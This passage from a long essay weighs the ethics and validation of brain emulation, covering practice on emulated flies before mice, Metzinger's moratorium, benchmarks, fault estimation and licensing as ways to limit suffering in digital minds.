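In the first row, people work on protection during the wait, so the delay removes five years of harm. In the second row, nobody does anything until emulated mice exist, and the delay makes things much worse because computers are cheaper by the time people start.

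When Caviola and Saad surveyed experts about pausing the creation of digital minds until 2040, supporters of a pause wanted time to improve the science, build institutions and prepare the public. Opponents worried that computing power would accumulate during the pause, and that developers would then release large numbers of digital minds at once. So delay is worthwhile only if somebody uses it to prepare, for instance by agreeing on tests that a mouse project must pass.

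Opponents of a pause also feared losing the chance to experiment while the stakes were low. Emulated flies could provide that chance, because a laboratory could test limits on the number of copies, or rules about who may run them, and learn which ones people ignore before emulated mice depend on those rules. The public fly projects of September 2026 are a discouraging start, since hundreds appeared within a month and nobody could limit them.

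### Success with flies as a reason to fund mice

The claim about funding has direct support from people who want brain emulation to succeed. Zanichelli and colleagues write that validated emulations of small organisms will be important for "guiding and justifying the large-scale investments required for mammalian projects". They also recommend that start-ups and focused research organisations (non-profit teams set up to build one thing) take on some of the work, with reliable long-term funding. A company that has promised its investors a mouse emulation has a strong reason to continue after the fly, whereas an academic laboratory can go back to studying flies.

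Funders currently have some reason to be sceptical of brain emulation. Several experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad noted that large brain simulation projects had failed to meet their goals and that money was now more likely to go to AI. A fly emulation that passed demanding tests would be a good answer to these doubts, so it would probably affect whether a mouse project gets funded.

A very small effect on funding is enough to cancel the benefit of practice. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the mammalian stage goes ahead, including the later use. The expected harm is then:

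$$\text{without practice: } 0.8 \times 11{,}000 = 8{,}800$$

$$\text{with practice: } 0.8 \times 10{,}850 + 100 = 8{,}780$$

Practice saves 20 units of expected harm, but with practice, each percentage point added to the chance of a mammalian stage adds about 108 units. If success with flies raises that chance by about 0.2 percentage points, from 80% to 80.2%, the added harm cancels the saving. If there were no later use, it would take a rise of about 2.4 points to cancel it.

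Nobody can predict the effect of a fly emulation on funding to within a fifth of a percentage point, so with these numbers we cannot tell whether practice reduces expected harm. Its effect on funding could easily matter more than all the mouse faults it prevents. The funding claim is therefore a more serious objection than the other two.

The objection is weaker if a mouse project is almost certain anyway, because practice can't raise a probability above 100%. In the example, the chance of a mouse project without practice would have to be above about 99.5% for the objection to fail. That seems too confident, because although researchers already run large models of mouse cortex, these are a long way from an emulation of a whole mouse.

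The case for practicing on worms and flies would also be stronger if practice reduced the harm in later use. If it cut that harm by 5%, it could raise the chance of a mammalian stage by about 4 percentage points before doing more harm than good.

Practice might make a mouse project less likely, because the fly emulation could fail. Suppose it has a 50% chance of success and only success produces fixes. If success raises the chance of a mammalian stage to 90% and failure lowers it to 60%, the expected harm falls from 8,800 units to about 8,280. If success raises it to 95% and failure lowers it only to 75%, the expected harm rises to about 9,380. A critic of practice therefore has to show that success would encourage funders more than failure would discourage them. That may be true of investors who are already enthusiastic, since they can blame a failure on a lack of data or money.

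The objection also depends on what researchers would do instead of practising first. If they would skip flies and go straight to mice, practising first adds a fly success that wouldn't otherwise have happened. But Zanichelli and colleagues want some researchers to emulate small animals while others develop the technology for mammals. A working fly emulation would impress funders just as much under that plan as it would if the mouse team waited for it, so the funding objection mostly disappears.

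If success with flies brings mouse emulation forward without making it more likely, the harm again depends on when protection arrives. In the example where protection arrives in 2050, starting in 2040 instead of 2045 adds about 740 units.

### If emulations replace living mice

The calculations so far include the harm that emulations suffer but not the harm they might prevent. If laboratories used emulated mice instead of living ones, for instance to test treatments faster and more cheaply, a mouse emulation project could reduce total suffering even if the emulations suffered too.

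Subtract the harm to living animals that working emulations would prevent. With practice, the mammalian stage causes 850 units in debugging and 10,000 in later use, so the results are:

| Harm to living animals prevented | Net harm of the mammalian stage | Effect of making it 1 percentage point likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,850 | 108.5 more |
| 5,000 | 5,850 | 58.5 more |
| 10,850 | 0 | none |
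| 12,000 | −1,150 | 11.5 less |
| 20,000 | −9,150 | 91.5 less |

Above 10,850 units, the funding objection becomes an argument for practice, because it would be a benefit if success with flies made a mouse project more likely. Bringing the project forward would also be an advantage, because it would spare living mice sooner. Whichever row is right, practice still saves 20 units by preventing faulty runs, because replacing living mice doesn't change how many faults researchers have to fix.

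However, the prevented harm might not be that large, because making experiments cheaper doesn't always reduce the number of animals used. A company that can screen ten times as many drugs on emulated mice may find more that look promising, and regulators may still want each of those tested on living mice.

Laboratories could also run many more experiments on emulations than they would on living animals. Suppose an experiment on a living mouse causes 1 unit of harm, and the same experiment on an emulated mouse causes an expected 0.1 units because there is a 10% chance that software feels anything. Replacing one living mouse experiment with ten emulated ones would leave the expected harm unchanged, and replacing it with a thousand would cause 100 units of expected harm to prevent 1. Emulations would reduce suffering only if laboratories gave up the experiments on living animals and limited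 the number of emulated ones, or if software turned out to feel nothing.

Human emulations would replace fewer existing experiments than animal emulations would. Researchers aren't allowed to do to volunteers what they do to mice, so many experiments on an emulated person would be new. The more of the 10,000 units of harm that comes from human emulations, the harder it is to offset the total by sparing laboratory animals.

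### Metzinger's moratorium

If later use could be that harmful, stopping emulation altogether might look better than debugging it in the right order. Metzinger proposes a global ban until 2050 on research that is intended to create artificial consciousness or is known to risk creating it. He wants to prevent an "explosion of negative phenomenology", a huge increase in conscious experiences that their subjects would avoid if they could. He thinks evolution caused one such explosion by producing animals that could suffer, and that conscious machines could cause a second.

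His argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody should risk increasing the total amount of suffering without very good reasons, especially if the increase could be dramatic and irreversible.
2. There is no good theory of consciousness, and no theory of suffering that applies to any kind of hardware, so nobody can calculate the risk from conscious machines.
3. It is unethical to take an incalculable risk of this size.
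4. Research that might create conscious machines should therefore stop until people understand consciousness and suffering much better.

He combines the ban with a duty to fund research on artificial suffering, and the results could end the ban before 2050 or extend it. This answers the claim that delay only postpones harm, because he wants people to spend the delay finding out how to prevent it.

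Later writers still use the argument. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) adds that an explosion would be harder to control because people would be unable to detect or relieve such suffering. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) repeats the warning that conscious software could be copied and run at high speed.

Metzinger also suggests where the research should begin. He thinks a system can suffer only if it meets four conditions:

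- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences states as its own.
- Some of those states are bad for it, in the sense that it wants them to end.
- It can't experience those states as mere representations, so it can't distance itself from them.

If engineers could reliably prevent any one of these, the system wouldn't suffer. *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (Agarwal and Edelman, 2020) proposes building machines that identify with awareness itself instead of with their model of themselves. Such a machine would still detect and avoid damage, but wouldn't experience it as happening to itself. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) questions whether a machine could get the benefits of suffering, such as learning to avoid harm, without the suffering.

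Brain emulators have less freedom than AI designers to try this, because an emulation has to reproduce the animal's internal causes. If a living mouse meets all four conditions, an accurate copy probably does too, unless consciousness requires living neurons. Removing one of the conditions would deliberately make the copy less accurate, as would the virtual painkillers that Sandberg proposed. It might be a good idea, but the emulation would be less useful for studying pain, fear or depression.

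The ban might also cover emulated flies. Metzinger wants a "red line" against intentionally creating artificial selves, "however rudimentary", and he thinks the simplest kind of self is the experience of being located in a body. If Barron and Klein are right that insects have something like this, an accurate fly emulation with a body could cross the line. A team convinced that flies feel nothing could say it wasn't knowingly risking anything. Eon would find this harder to say, because its founder has said that nobody knows what its fly experiences.

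He admits that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might create the first case of it. People who practise emulating fly brains to protect mice face the same problem. He also cites the writer Magnus Vinding's warning that a better understanding of suffering could help malicious people cause it.

Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, rejects Metzinger's argument for a worldwide ban. He says Metzinger makes a category error by treating imaginary machines as though they shared the properties of real animals. Humans are known to suffer, but nobody has built a conscious machine, so nobody has evidence that one would suffer the way humans do. Krzanowski thinks such speculation is fine in philosophy but can't justify a ban, though he agrees with the proposal as a general warning about uncontrolled AI.

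Krzanowski's objection seems to misread Metzinger as believing that every conscious system suffers, when the four conditions imply that some could not. The case for a ban requires only a realistic possibility of suffering, and people often take precautions against things that haven't happened yet. The objection is even weaker for brain emulations, which copy the processes that accompany suffering in animals. Someone could reply that copying those processes isn't enough, but that reply relies on the biological theory of consciousness rather than identifying a category error.

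A better objection is that the argument ignores the downsides of a ban. Metzinger assumes that reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness, which makes it easy to give up the good that conscious machines might do or enjoy. But a ban could also prolong suffering by keeping living mice in laboratories, if replacing them with emulated mice would prevent more pain than the emulations felt.

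Enforcement is also a problem. Metzinger served on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020. He says the group deliberately removed the risk of artificial suffering from its final documents, along with other long-term risks, mainly because industry lobbyists thought that discussing them would hurt their marketing. He concludes that scientists can't trust political institutions or large companies to handle such problems and will have to find a solution themselves. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with his call for a global ban, since scientists can't impose one on companies.

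Caviola and Saad asked the experts they surveyed whether a moratorium on digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad, leaving aside whether it was feasible. On a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), the mean answer was 5.1, and only 8 of the 65 people who answered thought it would be bad. Some worried that countries that ignored a moratorium could pull ahead, and that research might continue in secret with lower safety standards. Others feared that a temporary ban would become permanent.

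A narrower ban could allow work on worms and flies but forbid running a whole mammalian emulation. Success with flies would then be less likely to lead to a mouse project, because investors would know that the company couldn't legally run the mouse. In the example, if such a ban halved the chance of a mammalian stage from 80% to 40%, expected harm with practice would fall from 8,780 units to 4,440. That reduction of 4,340 units is over two hundred times the 20 units that practice saves. But if working emulations would have prevented 12,000 units of harm to living animals, the ban would lead to 460 more units of harm than allowing the research.

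## Tests to pass before moving from flies to mammals

A ban on running whole mammalian emulations could end once researchers pass an agreed set of tests on flies. Without this requirement, practising on flies may protect very few mice, because a team that runs mouse emulations before the fly results arrive will make mistakes that those results would have helped it avoid.

Requiring these tests need not stop all work on mice. Researchers who follow the parallel strategy of 2025 could keep mapping mouse brains and building computers to emulate them, and only hold off on running a complete model until fly emulations pass.

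### What a gate would measure

Judging by the faults in worm and fly models so far, a model should have to do at least four things:

1. Predict activity that its makers did not use for tuning, in animals they have not recorded before.
2. Predict what happens when experimenters stimulate or silence chosen neurons.
3. Behave like the animal in new situations, such as after a day without food.
4. Stay stable over runs of hours or days.

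The first test is the easiest to carry out, and a badly wrong model can pass it. García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, demonstrate this with a system whose state $x$ changes according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -(ax^3 - cx - d) + bu + \text{noise}$$

Here $u$ is an input that the experimenter controls, and $b$ is how strongly the system responds to it. The other letters determine where the system settles. If $u$ is zero, $b$ drops out of the equation, so no recording of the undisturbed system, however long, can reveal $b$.

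For example, if $a$ and $c$ are 1 and $d$ is 0, the system can settle at −1 or at +1. Two copies that have settled at −1, one with $b = 0.5$ and the other with $b = 1$, behave identically until they are disturbed. An input of 0.5 pushes the first copy with a force of 0.25 and the second with a force of 0.5. Ignoring noise, dislodging the system from −1 takes a force of about 0.385, so the first copy shifts slightly and returns when the input stops, while the second crosses to +1 and stays there. If the second copy were an emulated fly and the first a living one, a touch that the living fly recovered from would lock the emulation into a different pattern of activity.

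García Alanis and colleagues also trained two artificial neural networks on 60 simulated systems of this kind, one on undisturbed systems and the other on systems that had received inputs. They then adapted both to 20 new systems. With only two to five measurements of each, the network trained with inputs predicted the responses better. That is encouraging for mouse researchers, who will have few measurements of most neurons, but the simulated systems had one variable each and the measurements contained no errors. García Alanis and colleagues also warn that no finite set of tests can show that a model is right for every state and input.

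The tests also need pass marks, and researchers should agree on them before anyone sees the results. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026), which proposes inferring how neurons behave from detailed images of their molecules, warns that a programme without explicit targets risks becoming unfalsifiable. One of its example targets is predicting the size of a synapse's response to within a stated percentage. For whole animals, a natural pass mark is the variation between individuals. Researchers could silence the same neuron in 20 living flies and in the emulation, and pass the emulation if it differs from the average fly by no more than most of the 20 do.

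Reusing test data also makes a test less reliable. A team that fails the test, adjusts its model and tries again on the same recordings 20 times has in effect used those recordings for tuning. Somebody outside the team would need to keep a supply of experiments that no modeller has seen.

### The benchmarks that exist

There are no established tests yet for deciding when to move from flies to mammals. Zanichelli and colleagues reported in 2025 that the field lacks standard criteria for evaluating emulations. They compared the field to image recognition before ImageNet, a shared collection of labelled pictures released in 2009 that let researchers score competing programs in the same way.

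The most advanced benchmark for a whole brain, *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025), uses two hours of recordings from 71,721 neurons in a six-day-old zebrafish, which experienced nine visual conditions such as flashes and drifting stripes. A model receives either about four seconds or about four minutes of activity and predicts the next 30 seconds. Its score is the average difference between the predicted and recorded activity. For eight of the conditions, modellers train their model on 70% of the data, use 10% to choose between versions of it, and test it on the remaining 20%. They can't train on the ninth condition, so it provides a modest test of how the model handles new situations.

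A good ZAPBench score would prove little, because early results show that a model can do fairly well without representing any connections between neurons. One simple baseline repeats each neuron's average response to the same stimulus. When models had four seconds of activity as input, only 53 of 120 runs beat this baseline at predicting 30 seconds ahead. Giving models of the neurons' activity traces access to other neurons brought no clear benefit over predicting each neuron from its own past.

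ZAPBench is a forecasting contest that deliberately admits models with no biology in them, so that isn't a flaw. Lueckmann and colleagues acknowledge that the average error is a very limited measure, and that nobody knows how low it could go because brain activity is partly random. Researchers are mapping the wiring of the same fish, which will let modellers test whether wiring improves the predictions. But the benchmark involves no stimulation of individual neurons, and its 30-second forecasts are too short to reveal gradual failure.

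Other benchmarks cover other parts of a gate. Brain-Score compares models, mainly of the visual system, with brain recordings and with the behaviour of primates. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which a virtual animal passes if it behaves like the real one in new surroundings. For example, an artificial beaver might have to build a dam. Zanichelli and colleagues say this is still more of a concept than a worked-out test and would ignore mismatches inside the brain. The worm atlas already provides data that a benchmark for stimulating single neurons could use.

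A gate that combines several of these tests should require a minimum score on each one instead of averaging them. A model that scored 95% on three tests and 15% on its response to silenced neurons would average 75%, which might look good enough.

### Artificial brains with a known right answer

Even when a model passes a test against living animals, researchers can't count the faults they missed, because they don't know the animals' true settings. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested avoiding this problem with "phantom datasets", artificial data with a known right answer. For example, the program NETMORPH simulates neurons growing branches and connecting to one another. Researchers can cut the simulated network into virtual slices and run their tracing software on them. Because they know every connection in the original, they can count how many the software missed or wrongly added.

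Sandberg and Bostrom also wanted a "gold standard" model, built in the finest detail possible. Researchers would simplify it step by step and note when its behaviour noticeably changed, to learn which details they could safely omit.

The same idea could test a whole debugging team. One group takes a working fly model and treats it as the animal. It makes a copy, secretly plants faults in the copy and hands it to the debuggers, who may experiment on the "animal" but not read its code. Software engineers do something similar, called fault seeding, to find out how good their tests are. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

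| Planted fault | Planted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Lost connections | 20 | 19 |
| Synapses with the wrong sign | 20 | 18 |
| Missing signalling chemicals | 10 | 7 |
| Groups of synapses 4% too strong | 20 | 6 |

The team found 50 of the 70 faults, or 71%, but it missed most of the calibration failures.

A team's record at finding faults in flies may be a better guide to how it will do with mice than the score of its finished fly model. A perfect fly model can't rule out errors that arise only in mammals. But a team that misses 70% of small calibration failures in a fly, where it can examine every neuron, will probably do no better in a mouse.

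However, people can plant only the faults they think of. Before the worm experiments of 2023, few modellers would have thought to remove a neuropeptide signal that acts in under a second. Planting faults also means deliberately making faulty emulations, which is an ethical problem if emulated flies can feel. Teams could reduce this problem by testing their tracing software on phantom data, which doesn't require running an emulation, and by keeping planted faults away from circuits that respond to injury.

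### Estimating how many faults remain

Two teams can estimate the number of unknown errors in a model without planting any. Suppose they search the same fly emulation separately. The first finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 20 are on both lists.

The second team found 20 of the first team's 40 errors, which suggests that it finds about half of all errors. Its 30 errors are then about half the total:

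$$\text{total} \approx \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60$$

Together the teams found $40 + 30 - 20 = 50$ different errors, so about 10 remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. With numbers this small, sampling error alone means the true number of remaining errors could be anywhere from almost none to about 20.

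The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that no error is easier to find than another. The second assumption is almost certainly false. Suppose the model really contains 25 obvious errors and 200 subtle ones. The first team finds 24 obvious errors and 16 subtle ones, and the second finds 20 and 10. If they search independently within each group, the expected overlap is

$$\frac{24 \times 20}{25} + \frac{16 \times 10}{200} = 19.2 + 0.8 = 20$$

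The counts are the same as before, but 175 errors remain instead of 10. Teams that use the same software and read the same papers also tend to find the same errors, which again makes the estimate too low. If the teams divide the model between them, they will find few of the same errors and the estimate will be too high.

So anyone applying the gate should treat the figure of 10 as closer to a minimum. The figure would be more credible if the teams used different methods, for example if one compared the model with recordings and the other silenced neurons one at a time. Neither team can count a fault that all its tests miss, such as a missing hunger signal in a model tested only against well-fed flies.

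### Estimating how often a model crashes

Now suppose a laboratory runs its fly emulation 300 times and it never crashes. The true crash rate could still be above zero. If it were $p$ per run, the chance of seeing no crash would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

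The laboratory can therefore say with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below about 1%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 runs without a crash. A limit of 1% may be too high for a model that people will copy widely, since a rate just under 1% would mean almost 1,000 crashes in 100,000 runs.

The runs also have to be independent. Three hundred runs that begin from nearly the same state and receive the same inputs may provide little more evidence than one run. The laboratory would need to vary the starting state, the surroundings and the random noise. It would also need to restart the count whenever it changed the model, because a repair can introduce a new fault.

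The length of the runs matters as much as their number. If 300 one-second runs all finish without a crash, the laboratory has shown only that the crash rate is below about 1% per second. At a steady 1% per second, the chance of running for ten minutes without a crash is $0.99^{600}$, or about 0.2%, so the model could still crash in almost every ten-minute run.

The result applies only to that organism under those conditions. Stable runs of a fly emulation don't establish any limit on the crash rate of a mouse emulation, so the first 300 mouse runs would have to take place without that reassurance.

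### Safeguards to rehearse on flies

The first mouse runs will be risky regardless of the fly results, so a gate could also require teams to show that their safety measures work. They could test at least four of these measures on flies.

The simplest test is of an alarm that halts a run when activity starts to look like a seizure. The team could plant a runaway loop in a fly model and check how quickly the alarm stops it. An alarm that watches only the average firing rate would probably be too crude. In the hobbyist's fly model that fell into an endless loop, about 410 of 166,700 neurons fired 400 times a second, which adds only about one spike per second to the average across the nervous system. A separate alarm for each region would do better, though it might also interrupt normal bursts of activity. Neither kind would detect a pain circuit that was twice as active as it should be. And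 if Sandberg is right that an emulation having a seizure is probably not conscious, the alarm would mostly stop runs in which the emulation was unlikely to be suffering.

Short runs limit how long a faulty emulation can suffer each time. But 3,600 one-second runs still add up to an hour, and they would miss faults in sleep, hunger or learning. They also can't test stability over long periods. As a compromise, a team could double the run length in stages, from one second to about 17 minutes, moving to the next stage only after 300 runs without a crash. That would take about a week of emulated time, most of it at lengths the model had nearly reached before.

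Testing parts of an emulation separately can miss faults in the loops between them, as happened with the macaque cortex model. Researchers could measure how many faults this misses in flies by debugging the visual system, the central brain and the nerve cord separately, then joining them and counting the new faults. If half of all serious faults appeared only after joining, mouse researchers would know not to rely on separate tests.

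Teams could also leave out pain signals, as Sandberg proposed in Live Science. The program that simulates the body generates the pain signals from the skin, so the easiest approach is to switch them off there, without altering the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom had already suggested in 2008 that an emulation might not need to feel pain from simulated inflammation.

Leaving out the body's pain signals would not stop a fault inside the brain from producing pain, as happens to people who feel pain in an amputated limb. Removing the brain's own pain circuits might prevent that, but it would hide any faults in those circuits until someone restored the circuits, perhaps to test a painkiller. Fly researchers could at least find out how much the rest of an animal's behaviour changes without the body's pain signals.

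Leaving out pain signals also doesn't prevent boredom or a sense of confinement. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an "adequate" virtual environment, which is good enough for testing, from a convincing one. They thought a person might find an adequate environment confining, and that convincing ones might be necessary for the long-term well-being of emulated mammals. An emulated mouse with no pain signals could still spend a long stability test in an empty box. Fly emulations are poor practice for preventing boredom because nobody knows what would bore a fly.

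### Who could make laboratories wait

A voluntary agreement to wait would be easy to start, but any one team could easily break it. If five teams could each run a mouse emulation and each independently had a 90% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all five would wait is 59%. Teams that waited would still avoid some faulty runs, but the least patient team would run the first mouse emulation.

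In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) argues for a "run-ahead principle", under which rules on developing sentient AI should always be stricter than the risks of current technology would justify, to account for where the technology could credibly go. He worries that a breakthrough could come as suddenly as the atomic bomb did for people outside the Manhattan Project, especially while research is secretive and commercial. He also compares the problem to factory farming, which would have been much easier to prevent in the 1950s than it is to reverse now.

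For brain emulation, this principle means setting the requirements for moving to mice while the best fly models are still crude. Nobody yet knows which tests matter, so early rules could be badly designed. A regulator could reduce this risk by fixing the kinds of test now and revising the pass marks as fly research progresses.

Birch also addresses whom the rules should cover. Metzinger's ban would spare teams that don't knowingly risk creating consciousness, but Birch objects that people can be reckless without knowing it, like a drunk driver who believes he is driving safely. He considers, as one alternative, covering any research that copies, neuron by neuron, the nervous system of an animal for which sentience is a realistic possibility. That rule would cover mouse emulations whatever their makers believed, and might cover fly emulations.

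Birch thinks that evidence of sentience we accept in an animal should also count in a neuron-by-neuron emulation of it, whereas in a language model such evidence may only reflect imitation of human writing. But if modellers tune an emulated mouse until it flinches correctly, its flinch is also an imitation. Birch's rule is more convincing for an emulation that has passed the tests of silencing and stimulating neurons, which are harder to pass by copying behaviour.

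Regulators could enforce these tests by making a licence to run a whole mammalian emulation depend on results from flies. British researchers already need a licence for experiments on living mice. SelfAwarePatterns' *The edge of sentience in AI*, a blog post about the book, reports that Birch favours oversight and licensing over a moratorium. Finding independent examiners would be difficult in a field of fewer than 500 people. Philip Shiu, one of the five people who wrote the 2025 report, discloses that he owns shares in Eon Systems, which would be among the first companies to need a licence.

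Funders could act sooner than governments. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a comprehensive mouse programme to cost between $100 million and billions of dollars, and to need a large central facility instead of many separate laboratories. A charity or public agency that pays for such a facility could make the gate a condition of its grant. It could not impose that condition on a privately funded company, although the company might still need the facility's data.

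Restricting access to the mouse connectome is probably the best way to enforce the tests. Controlling computers would be much harder, because a simple mouse model would fit on a handful of leading chips. Whoever makes the first complete mouse connectome could give it only to teams that have passed the tests. This would slow down ordinary neuroscience, which benefits from open data. It would also work only until somebody else mapped a mouse, which may not take long if Schons is right about falling costs. If its makers publish the connectome before the rules are in place, hobbyists could be running mouse models within days, as they were with the fly.
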